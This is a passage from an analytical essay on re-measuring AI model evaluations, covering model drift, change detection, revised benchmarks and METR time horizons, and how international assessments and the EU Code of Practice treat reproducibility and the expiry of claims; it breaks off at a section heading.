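An early re-measurement of a commercial model caused a public dispute in July 2023. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They sent the same prompts to both snapshots of each model at a temperature of 0.1, so the design fits the change formula. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4 did worse in June on two of four tasks, writing code and recognising prime numbers. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* describes the headlines about whether ChatGPT was getting dumber. Zou told the magazine that it was very difficult to tell in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

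Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the study had found a change in behaviour but no evidence of lost capability. A model has a capability if it can do a task under some prompt, and its behaviour is what it does in response to a particular prompt. They argued that chatbots acquire capabilities in pre-training, which takes months and is never repeated, while companies regularly adjust behaviour through cheaper fine-tuning. We should therefore expect behaviour to vary a lot while capability stays much the same.

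Narayanan and Kapoor also found faults in the tests. In the code task, an answer counted as correct only if the whole text would run as a program, so the June version lost marks for adding helpful text around its code. In the mathematics task, the model had to say whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and all 500 were. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers, they found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". The model's usual guess had changed, which looked like a severe loss of ability because the original test contained only primes.

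Chen and colleagues later revised their paper, testing the models on 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June answers support the point about guessing, because GPT-4 was right on 99.8% of the composites and 2.4% of the primes. The same snapshot could have scored anything between those two figures, depending on the mix of primes and composites.

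The two tests used different composites, which could explain why the revised result of 84% is far better than guessing, while Narayanan and Kapoor found all the versions equally bad. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30, to rule out shortcuts such as looking at the last digit. This left only about 5% of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000. Chen and colleagues drew from all composites in that range, more than four fifths of which are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The March version could spot such numbers easily, rejecting 16,450 because it is even and 9,175 because it is divisible by 5. It could therefore do well on the ordinary mix and very badly on the hard cases.

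Whether GPT-4 had lost an ability depends more on the prompt. Chen and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step. In March GPT-4 did so, with answers averaging 638 characters. In June it ignored the instruction and wrote about four characters, in effect only "Yes" or "No". They also tested both snapshots without the instruction, and repeated the comparison on a second task, counting "happy" numbers. (A number is happy if replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits, again and again, eventually gives 1.)

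| Task | Prompt | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite | Asks for steps | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Prime or composite | Does not ask | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| Counting happy numbers | Asks for steps | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Counting happy numbers | Does not ask | 27.0% | 32.0% |

With the step-by-step prompt, accuracy on happy numbers fell by 48 points. Without it, accuracy rose by 5 points, a change that could be due to chance with 500 questions. Most of the fall on both tasks therefore came from the June version not writing out its working. A different prompt might have made it do so, but these four rows don't show whether such a prompt existed.

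Chen and colleagues asked what happens to people who keep using the same prompts after an update, so using the same harness for both snapshots was right. An update can break a product that these users had working, and Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that this matters. To test whether a model has lost capability, evaluators would instead have to spend equal effort finding good prompts for each snapshot and compare the best results. The prompts may then differ, but the procedure for finding them is part of the harness and must stay the same.

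### Changes that nobody announces

OpenAI had labelled its March and June snapshots, so Chen and colleagues knew they were comparing different versions. Providers can also change a hosted model without changing its name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. An evaluator who assumed that the same name meant the same model could have mistaken the second result for a failed reproduction.

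The obvious way to catch such changes is to run a benchmark every day, but it is expensive. One volunteer project that tested five models four times a day stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a much cheaper method. They send a model the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens, which some providers supply. These numbers vary slightly between identical requests, for the reasons described under reproduction, so one comparison proves nothing. The method is to

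1. collect several replies from each of two periods,
2. average the log probability of each token within each period,
3. take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and
4. average those differences into one number.

They test whether that number could be due to chance by shuffling the replies between the two periods many times and counting how often the shuffled replies give a number at least as large. In trials on small open models they had deliberately altered, the method could detect a single step of extra training. Checking one service every hour costs about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for a small benchmark of algebra questions.

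They then monitored 189 services from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They counted a change as suspected only if the difference between one day and the next was large in itself and at least 12 standard deviations above the service's recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. The service a user gets from an open-weight model can change even though the published weights don't, because the provider decides which version to serve and how. Three of the 10 providers (OpenAI, Hyperbolic and DeepSeek) had no suspected changes. The monitoring covered 19 OpenAI models for a combined 6.9 years, which is long enough to suggest a rate below about one change per model every two years.

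Nobody has confirmed the 37 changes. Two of the providers that Chauvin and colleagues contacted declined to give details, although one, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. Two others did not reply. The method also cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. In one case the probabilities stayed the same while the text of the tokens changed, probably because of a superficial change in how the service turns tokens into text. Only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log probabilities.

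Other methods need only the text. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, compare the distribution of linguistic features in two samples of a model's writing. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) proposes searching for "border inputs", prompts for which two or more first tokens are almost equally likely. A tiny change in the model can visibly shift how often each of these tokens appears. In tests on deliberately altered models, this method was about as accurate as those that use log probabilities, and it cost a thirtieth as much as the next best text-only method. Similar near-ties made Zhu and Zhang's judge models unstable, which is a problem when the goal is a stable ranking, but they also make small changes in a model easier to detect.

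A one-letter prompt can detect that a model has changed, but it cannot show whether the model has become better at chemistry or more willing to help with a cyberattack. Any method also needs a baseline for how often an unchanged model gives different answers to the same question. Chen and colleagues measured baselines of 2.8% and 7.0%, whereas 67.6% of GPT-4's answers about happy numbers changed between March and June. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* criticises earlier studies of drift because none of them states the smallest change it could have detected. Without that figure, a study that finds no change may simply have used too coarse a test.

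For an evaluator, the lightweight methods are most useful alongside a longer test. Checking a hosted model at the start and end of the test, and again when someone cites the result, would show whether the model is still the one the claim describes.

### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

Developers also give evaluators several versions of one model before or shortly after its release. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published by the UK institute AISI in April 2026, describes a simulated attack called The Last Ones. The model starts with access to a small corporate network and has to take it over in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. AISI then received a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model,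 which finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

The success rate doubled, but 20 attempts are weak evidence that the newer checkpoint is better at this task. If the two checkpoints were equally good, the 9 successes could have fallen anywhere among the 20 attempts. By Fisher's exact test, about 37% of the possible arrangements give a split at least as uneven as 3 and 6 (p ≈ 0.37), so a gap this large would be unremarkable between two identical models.

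The result is also no evidence that the checkpoints are equal. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, ten attempts with each checkpoint would give a significant difference only about one time in eight. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, AISI would need about 40 attempts with each. At up to 100 million tokens per attempt, that could take 8 billion tokens.

AISI's second simulation adds some evidence. The earlier checkpoint never completed Cooling Tower, an attack on a network that controls industrial equipment, and the newer one completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. If the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts, the two simulations together give a p-value of about 0.07, which is suggestive but above the usual 0.05 threshold. Comparing the number of steps completed in each attempt would use more of the data, because the completion count treats an attempt that stops at step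 31 the same as one that stops at step 2.

The calculation assumes that only the checkpoint changed. Both sets of tests used ten attempts and a limit of 100 million tokens on a simulation of the same name. AISI does not say in either post whether the agent software and the simulation version also stayed the same. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the original tests of The Last Ones used a simple agent that had standard hacking tools and condensed long histories so the model could continue. Small changes to such software can matter. On ARC-AGI-3, condensing the history was one of the two settings that nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. Rerunning the earlier checkpoint in the later set-up would remove the doubt, but only AISI or Anthropic could do it.

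The comparison hardly matters for some purposes, such as showing that the model could finish The Last Ones, which three completed attacks had already established in April. The April finding that did not hold up was that the model could not complete Cooling Tower. AISI had cautioned that this failure did not show the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. But according to The Decoder, Anthropic's partners also received the newer checkpoint, so a reader who relied on the April post in May would have underestimated the model in use.

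AISI concludes that notable jumps in capability "do not always require new model releases". If so, Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that capability stays largely fixed after pre-training is a poor guide to current models, though their distinction between capability and behaviour still holds.

### When the test changes as well

The same evaluator can report different figures for one unchanged snapshot after revising its test. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon at 289 minutes in 2025 and 320 minutes in January 2026. Between the two estimates, METR replaced some tasks, added others, and switched from its own testing software, Vivaria, to UK AISI's Inspect. It ran several models on more than one combination of task set and software, so a reader can separate the effects of the two changes. The table gives 50% time horizons in minutes.

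| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | Not run | 320 |

For Claude Opus 4.5, the new software lowered the estimate by 19 minutes and the new tasks raised it by 50. For o3, the new software lowered the estimate by 16 minutes on the old tasks but raised it by 3 on the new ones, so the software's effect depends on the tasks. Some of these differences are noise. But METR found that GPT-4o and o3 succeeded significantly more often on the old tasks in Vivaria, perhaps because Vivaria's prompts suited them better.

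The added tasks also made the estimate more precise. The upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. Keeping a test unchanged would keep scores comparable but would also preserve the test's weaknesses. METR accepted that the new tasks measure a slightly different quantity to get a better test.

On 3 March 2026 METR changed its figures again, this time without running any new tests. It had saved every pass and fail, so it could correct the old figures by re-analysis. METR (2026) explains that its curve-fitting had included a penalty on steep curves, which flattened the curve relating success to task length. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier ones. A reader who missed the change and compared a newer model's figure from April with an older model's figure from January would understate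 the improvement. To guard against this, METR includes the correction in a dated list of changes on its page of current estimates.

METR's investigation also found a case where a better model would get a worse score. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, although it sometimes failed very easy tasks. When the analyst replaced its results on all tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours. The easy failures had made the fitted curve shallower, so without them it dropped more steeply and crossed 50% sooner. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. If Anthropic released an update that only fixed those easy failures, a re-measurement on the same harness would show a 25% decline in METR's headline figure. Anyone who reports a change in a fitted quantity should therefore check the raw success rates too.

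FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, changed because many of its problems contained errors. The original had 350 problems, 50 of them in the hardest group, Tier 4. By systems-analysis.ru's count, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12 for the second version of June 2026, or 42% of the original set. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 and removed 7. Early scores come from the uncorrected set and recent ones from the corrected set, so the rise between them reflects both better models and corrections to the test.

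Removing problems can shift a score by itself. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, at 88% on the corrected Tier 4, or 38 of 43 problems. If the seven removed problems were still in the set and marked wrong, the same 38 answers would give 76%. Epoch AI did bridging runs, testing a selection of earlier models on the corrected set. According to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, scores rose while the ranking of models stayed broadly similar. Readers could therefore still use the old results, with some caution, to see which model is ahead, but to see how much models have improved they need both scores from the second version.

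Replacing the judge model can change the scores even when the questions and answers stay the same. Sprigler, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *CARE-MH*, tried to repeat three benchmarks of how well language models support people with mental health problems. Because the original judges for one benchmark, MentalChat16K, were no longer available, they used newer models from the same two companies to grade the same saved responses. GPT-4.1 replaced GPT-4 Turbo, and Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced Gemini Pro. Both new judges gave lower scores on nearly every measure. Scores fell most for empathy, active listening and holistic understanding, and changed less for safety and open-mindedness.

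A company that had updated its support chatbot in the same period and tested it with the new judge would probably have measured a drop in empathy, even if the chatbot's responses had not changed. Because Sprigler and colleagues graded the old responses with the new judges, they could attribute the whole drop to the judges. Regrading works even when the tested model is no longer available, provided that someone has saved its responses. It does not show which judge is right. The newer judges may recognise shallow empathy better or may simply be harsher, and only a comparison with human graders could settle which.

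### When a claim should expire

A claim about a past result, such as that one checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, stays true after the model changes. A claim in the present tense, such as "Claude Mythos Preview cannot complete Cooling Tower", needs an expiry date or a condition under which it expires, because people will go on reading it as a description of the product. Chauvin and colleagues observe that regulators tend to assess a model once and assume that the provider keeps serving the same one. An expired claim may still be true of the current version, but it is unsupported until someone measures again.

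The most natural trigger for re-measurement is an update to the model, because the update is what undermines the earlier claim. The two Mythos checkpoints show that even an update without a new name may matter. The main objection is that if every minor update voided every result, evaluators would do little except repeat tests, and developers would have a reason to delay useful repairs. The rule also depends on someone reporting the update, and many providers do not. A graded response would partly meet the main objection. An alarm or a notice from the provider would prompt a short test on a sample of the original items, and only a difference larger than a tolerance set in advance would lead to a full re-measurement. Claims about severe risks would still need the full re-measurement, because a short test can miss a change in a rare but dangerous ability.

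A change to a model's system prompt, tools or safeguards can alter what users get while the weights stay the same. In three incidents in 2025, users of X received a version of the chatbot Grok with a modified system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. Its developer, xAI, blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a faulty update. Earlier tests of Grok's behaviour would not have described what those users saw. New tools, such as web search or a better memory, can also make an old estimate of capability too low. Discarding every earlier result after such a change would be wasteful, though. A new request filter does not affect a measurement of a model's virology knowledge made with its safeguards switched off, but it does affect a claim that the public service refuses dangerous requests. Evaluators can therefore tell which claims to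 re-measure only if each original claim lists the parts of the system on which it depends.

An expiry date works even if nobody announces that the model has changed. It also covers open-weight models, whose weights may never change but whose users keep finding better prompts and tools. Larger token budgets are covered too, and AISI expects that performance on its simulations would keep improving beyond 100 million tokens. But the date is arbitrary, so sound claims can expire and outdated ones can stand until it arrives. As a rough guide, Chauvin and colleagues found 0.86 suspected changes per service per year. If changes came at random at that rate, 19% of services would have changed at least once within three months, 35% within six and 58% within a year. A twelve-month limit would then be too long for most services. For OpenAI's models, where they found no changes, the same limit might be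 unnecessarily short. Many of the 37 suspected changes may also have had no effect on any claim worth making.

The three triggers fail in different circumstances, so it is best to use all three and let a claim lapse at whichever comes first. The date then covers changes that nobody reported, and evaluators can set it later for a pinned or downloaded snapshot than for a service with no version record. A claim that a model cannot do something should have an earlier date than a claim that it can, because an update, a new tool, a larger budget or a cleverer prompt could make it false. A claim that a model can do something usually survives better tools, and becomes false only if an update removes the ability.

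## How international assessments handle evaluation evidence now

Governments receive international scientific assessments of AI from two sources, the International AI Safety Report and a United Nations panel. Evaluators and regulators publish separate guidance for people who test AI systems. The assessments and the guidance all discuss the quality of evidence, but they call for different checks and seldom distinguish between a result that others could reproduce and one that someone has reproduced.

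### The International AI Safety Report

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) summarises research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people can manage them. The series began after a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park in 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and writes it with a team of over 30 members. Specialists comment on early drafts. Senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and a panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations then review a consolidated draft. The writers decide which comments to adopt.

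The 18 companies listed as reviewers include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. Their staff know details of their tests that outsiders don't, so they can correct mistakes. The companies also have an interest in mild wording, so it matters that the writers decide the final text.

The report uses scientific, technical and socioeconomic evidence published before December 2025. Its reference list includes journal articles, preprints, company system cards and a few product pages, so peer review was evidently not a condition for inclusion. Requiring it would have excluded most of what is known about the newest models, because developers publish that information themselves on the day of release.

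The writers flag this dependence with an asterisk on any reference that a for-profit AI company published, or for which more than half of the authors work at such a company. In the report's table of example language models, 11 of the 12 references have an asterisk. The exception is the one for Apertus, a Swiss academic model. The marking is incomplete, since the reference for AlphaFold 3, a system from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, has no asterisk.

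The asterisk is useful for identifying results published by a company, but it doesn't show whether anyone has checked them. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA Diamond score, yet a citation of DeepSeek's paper would have the same asterisk as a citation of a company figure that nobody has checked. An academic paper that only repeats a company's figure would have no asterisk.

Bengio and colleagues distinguish risks with "robust empirical evidence", such as harms from AI-generated media, from risks for which the case rests on modelling, laboratory studies or theory. They also warn of an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. Closing that gap requires replication by methods closer to real use, rather than reruns of the same tests.

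The British government's page on the *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, the series' earlier title, lists principles including transparency, evidence-based evaluation and openness about where and why experts disagree. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. The team published two shorter "Key Updates", on capabilities in October 2025 and on safeguards in November 2025, and the second edition in February 2026.

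### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus on 26 August 2025. According to the United Nations, the panel's mandate is to produce an annual scientific assessment of the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity, and two co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa.

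The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first output, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026. The panel calls evaluation methods "underdeveloped" and the institutions that could assess models independently "embryonic". It also says that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models themselves. According to the report's web page, the panel plans to publish further briefs on fast-moving topics and an annual report in time for a UN meeting in New York in May 2027.

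Ressa told reporters that the panel had deliberately required broad scientific agreement before including a finding (The National, *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation*, 2026). The report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. This rule protects governments from the views of a single faction. But readers can't infer from the 40 experts' agreement or disagreement about a test result whether other teams have rerun the test and confirmed it.

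The panel writes in the executive summary that, according to one study, the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. This range probably combines two of METR's results for different periods, about seven months since 2019 and a little over four since 2023. A reader who takes it as uncertainty about a single rate would miss the apparent acceleration. The panel fairly warns that the range comes from "one study", but does not say in the summary whether other teams have found the same trend on other tasks.

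Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object that the panel has not made clear how it understands, secures and demonstrates its independence. For evaluation evidence, the panel's independence from the International AI Safety Report matters too. Bengio leads or co-leads both groups, and at least two members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the report. The two groups also draw on much of the same small literature. Governments should therefore not count their agreement as two separate confirmations.

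### Guidance for the people who run the tests

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, sets out good practice for outside evaluators. Besides the logs and version records described earlier, the network recommends several trials per item. It advises evaluators to choose a number of trials that suits their budget and to record it. It also advises them to number the versions of an evaluation, so that anyone can trace a score to the exact test that produced it.

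Evaluators often improve prompts and settings by trial and error, and if they do this on the items used for the final score, the score will be too high. The network therefore also suggests tuning on 70 to 80% of the items and reporting results only on the remaining 20 to 30%. This makes the score less precise. For GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, it leaves between 40 and 59, and at CAISI's score of 91.4 for GLM-5.2, the standard error would rise from 2.0 points to between 3.7 and 4.4. The network adds that these percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of items matters more. To reproduce the score, a second team would also need to know which items were in the final set.

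The advice on developers' scores is meant only to detect when a provider serves a model badly, for example at reduced precision or with a faulty conversation template. Evaluators should run a small exploratory set, check that the results are broadly consistent with the developer's score or other published scores, and investigate large discrepancies. The network suggests using about two to five items. Suppose a model normally answers 90% of items correctly and a fault lowers this to 70%. On five items, the faulty version would still get at least four right about 53% of the time. A set this small can expose a complete breakdown, but it cannot confirm the developer's score.

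Using published scores as the reference also biases outside results towards the companies' own, because evaluators correct only the errors that cause disagreement. Evaluators could limit this bias by writing down in advance which discrepancies they will investigate and by auditing some matching results too.

Preregistration could help here, but it appears only in the document's list of terms. The network calls it best practice and defines it as documenting, reviewing and approving the experiments and draft reports before work on the model begins. An evaluator could therefore follow every step the document gives for planning and running an evaluation and still choose the analysis after seeing the data.

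The network limits its guidance to automated tests, mostly of capability, that somebody else has already designed. It leaves out:

- tests of agents, although it says that many of the practices apply to them;
- attempts to break a model's safeguards;
- assessments that need specialist expertise;
- tests of how a model tends to behave;
- studies of how much a model helps people with a task;
- "open-world" evaluations.

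The guidance also excludes the interpretation of results. These omissions are reasonable in a first guide for new evaluators. But METR's time horizons and AISI's simulated attacks are agent tests, and claims about weapons depend on specialist judgement and studies of people. The guidance therefore covers the simplest evidence in an international assessment better than the evidence behind its most serious claims.

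The network builds on the NIST AI 800-2 draft, which is broader. NIST published the draft on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. It applies to agent systems as well as language models, and one of its three main sections covers analysing and reporting results. NIST also asked readers which of its practices already exist and which are still emerging, a sign that the field was unsettled. The document is voluntary, and in July the network still cited it as an initial public draft. When NIST announced the draft, it named reproducibility as an aim but did not mention replication or re-measurement.

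### Reproducibility in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate the most advanced general-purpose models. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to comply. Appendix 3.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* commits signatories to evaluations of "high scientific and technical rigour" that have "internal validity", "external validity" and "reproducibility".

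The glossary defines reproducibility as the ability "to obtain consistent model evaluation results" using the same "input data, computational techniques ...". This definition closely follows the National Academies' wording and is ambiguous in the same way, because "input data" could mean the benchmark questions or the model's saved answers. The Code's examples include reproductions by independent third parties, which suggests that running the model again counts as reproduction.

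However, a reproduction is only one way a company can demonstrate reproducibility. Under the glossary, it can also do so through successful peer review, by securely releasing data, code and methods to the EU's AI Office, or by using publicly available interfaces, standards and tools. A company could therefore meet the requirement even if nobody had ever rerun its test. If an assessment cited such a result as "reproducible under the Code", readers could easily think it had been reproduced.

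The three requirements resemble an earlier proposal. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, a working paper, recommended four standards:

- internal validity, the extent to which results are true within the test setting and free of flaws in the method;
- external validity, the extent to which results indicate how the model behaves elsewhere;
- reproducibility, defined almost exactly as in the Code;
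- portability, the ease with which different institutions can run and assess the same evaluation on their own equipment.

Paskov and colleagues give an example of weak external validity. Meta tested how often its Llama 3 model complied with harmful requests, but anyone can cheaply remove an open-weight model's safeguards by training it further. Meta's test could therefore be perfectly reproducible but still a poor guide to the risk.

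The Code omits portability from its list, though its mention of public tools covers part of the idea. Paskov and colleagues proposed that companies securely release the random seed and the outputs of steps that nobody can repeat exactly, which would let others recompute results even after a model has been withdrawn, whereas the Code asks for "adequate amounts" of evaluation data without specifying those outputs.

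The other requirements include some replication. Repeating evaluations under different conditions, such as with stronger prompts or in other environments, is one possible sign of internal validity. Signatories must also let qualified independent evaluators test their models, unless the model is similar to, or safer than, one already judged safe, or the company searched early and still could not appoint a qualified evaluator. In the second case, the company must take the extra uncertainty into account. The independent evaluators do not have to repeat the company's tests, so the company's own figures may remain unchecked.

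To track changes over time, signatories run lighter tests at trigger points, such as a set interval, a stage of development or a change in the model's tools. These tests "need not adhere to Appendix 3", so the reproducibility requirement does not apply to them. That keeps frequent testing practical. But a company that compares a light test with an earlier full evaluation may not be able to tell whether a different result comes from the model or the harness.

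The table sets out how far the guidance supports each kind of check.

| Text | Reproduction | Replication | Re-measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Network | Logs, settings and version records make a rerun possible | Advises combining automated tests with other methods, but gives no procedure | Numbered test versions and constant scoring, but no bridging runs |
| Paskov and colleagues | Secure release of data, code, seeds and some outputs | Tests of validity, with expert input on real risks | Standards that a taskforce would keep up to date |
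| European Commission | Requires that results be reproducible, but not that anyone reproduce them | Varied conditions as a sign of validity, and outside tests with exceptions | Lighter tests at trigger points, exempt from the reproducibility requirement |

Scientists writing an international assessment may also have trouble getting the material. Under the Code, companies send the details to the AI Office. They publish summaries only where these are necessary to assess or reduce risks, and they remove sensitive parts. So scientists who write for governments elsewhere could know that a European regulator has the files but be unable to examine them.

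### The climate panel's scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has a common vocabulary for the strength of evidence. Mastrandrea and colleagues set it out in a 2010 guidance note for the panel's report authors. For each key finding, report authors judge the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, and separately judge agreement as low, medium or high. They then combine the two into a level of confidence, from very low to very high. Confidence is a judgement rather than a probability. Where report authors can estimate a probability, they use another scale, on which "very likely" means at least 90%.

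Bengio and colleagues do not define a comparable scale when they describe their process. Rating evidence separately from agreement would suit AI well, because ten experts might all expect a new model to be good at hacking (high agreement) although only one institute has tested it, in ten attempts (limited evidence). The UN panel's consensus rule combines the two judgements, so its readers cannot tell whether a model has been tested this little or extensively.

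The amount of evidence is harder to transfer. Climate scientists can compare thermometers, satellites, ocean buoys and ice cores, which have different faults. For a new AI model, ten reports may all depend on the same company's access, the same hosted version and the same few benchmarks. Suppose n estimates have errors of equal size, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. Their average is then as precise as the average of this many independent estimates:

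n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With ten estimates and a correlation of 0.5, the result is 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8. Publishing more estimates with the same correlation cannot raise it above 1/ρ, which is 2. The ten estimates are therefore worth less than two independent studies, but an author who counted papers would call the evidence robust. The true correlation between AI evaluations is unknown, so the formula cannot be used to grade the evidence.

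Selective publication is a further problem, because companies choose which results to release and a scale based on published work does not reflect the ones they withhold. Reviewers who use GRADE, a grading system in medicine, lower their certainty when they suspect bias or unpublished results. In this respect, GRADE may suit AI evidence better than the climate scales do. Under either system, reviewers would still need to find out who had access to what, and a confident label would be misleading if they had only guessed.

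Climate scientists can become more certain about how much the planet warmed in the twentieth century as studies accumulate, but confidence in a finding about "current systems" in AI should fall as new models appear, until someone measures again.

### Slow reports and fast models

Singer and Munga (2026), who both contributed to the International AI Safety Report, called it the largest global collaboration on AI safety to date when it came out on 3 February. Consulting so many people takes time, and the report appeared about nine weeks after its cut-off for evidence and a year after the first edition.

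Models changed faster than that. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the lead changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks. At that pace, the lead would probably change at least once between the cut-off and publication, and about seven more times before an edition a year later. The UN panel's plan leaves ten months between its preliminary report and the meeting in May 2027, long enough for about six changes.

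The IPCC can tolerate a longer delay. For its 2021 report on the physical science, it stopped accepting new papers at the end of January and published in August. The planet is warming by roughly 0.2 °C per decade, so it warmed by about 0.01 °C between those dates. If the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, it grows by a factor of 2.7 to 5.7 in ten months.

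Changes in which model leads exaggerate the problem in one way, because a new leader may be only slightly better than the last, without changing any finding about risk. A specific finding is a better test. Bengio and colleagues report that AI agents can "reliably complete" some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. If "reliably" means 80% of the time, METR's figures from March 2026 already put Claude Opus 4.6 at more than an hour. The statement fairly summarized the evidence before December, but readers who took it to describe the best model in March would have been wrong by a factor of two.

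Other statements in the same report differ in how long they will stay true. The finding that an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in one competition's software will remain true. But Bengio and colleagues write that current systems lack the capabilities to escape human control in a lasting way, and the summary gives no date after which readers should stop relying on that claim.

Both groups describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may choose poor policies and those that wait for proof may act too late. The United Nations report also includes "a commitment to revision", with updates during the year. A short brief can publish a new result much sooner than an annual report can. But if the updates appear only as separate documents, someone who opens the July text in March 2027 will still find the old sentence, with nothing to show that a newer measurement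 has replaced it.

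## Which check each kind of claim needs

The experts who write an international assessment cannot repeat every test they cite, so they must decide which check each claim needs. A check is necessary if the experts should not treat a claim as established without it. It is sufficient if they need nothing more until the claim expires. Which check is necessary or sufficient depends on whether the claim concerns a single test, a model's abilities, the people who use the model or a past event.

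### Reported scores

A claim that a model achieved a certain score on a named test needs at least a recomputation. A reproduction by a second team is enough, because the claim covers only that test.

In February 2026 Anthropic corrected the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, changing the model's score on MMMU-Pro, a set of questions with images, from 70.7% to 70.6%. Recomputing a score from the saved outputs can reveal an error this small, but rerunning the evaluation cannot, because chance moves the score by more than 0.1 percentage points.

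Errors in the stated settings cause more trouble because they can make a correct score fail to reproduce. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 first gave one test a limit of 1 million tokens, and Anthropic corrected this six days later to an unlimited budget. A second team following the original text would have stopped the model at 1 million tokens and might have measured a lower score. A failed reproduction therefore shows that something is wrong with the score, the description or the choice of snapshot, and the teams have to compare their files to find out which.

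A successful reproduction can also leave a problem undetected. In November 2025 Anthropic replaced a chart of Claude Opus 4.5's results on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, because it showed scores on the public test questions instead of the semi-private ones. Anthropic also corrected its description of the training data, which had included the public test questions. A second team could have matched the original chart exactly, but those scores were poor evidence of how the model handles unfamiliar puzzles.

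### Demonstrated capabilities

One genuine success is enough to show that a model can do something, so checking this kind of claim requires examining the record of that success to confirm that the model did the work itself, within the rules. A claim that the model can do it reliably also needs repeated runs.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) contains a claim of each kind. When Anthropic asked the model to cut the loading times of every page of a web app, the model succeeded 39 out of 40 times. If these were 40 independent attempts, the 95% interval for the success rate is about 87% to 99.9%. The result covers only one app, so a claim about web apps in general would need a replication on others.

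Anthropic also reports that one tester used the model to migrate 680,000 lines of code in less than a day, a job that would have taken a team of engineers weeks. Other teams cannot repeat this without the tester's code. Before an assessment cites the migration as a demonstrated capability, someone independent should at least run the migrated software and check that it works.

A failed repeat is weak evidence against a demonstrated capability. A model that succeeds in 30% of its attempts will fail a single repeat 70% of the time, and will fail ten in a row about 3% of the time. Such failures lower the estimate of the model's reliability. To overturn the demonstration, a critic has to find a flaw in the original success, such as the model having had access to the answer.

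### Rates of behaviour and refusal

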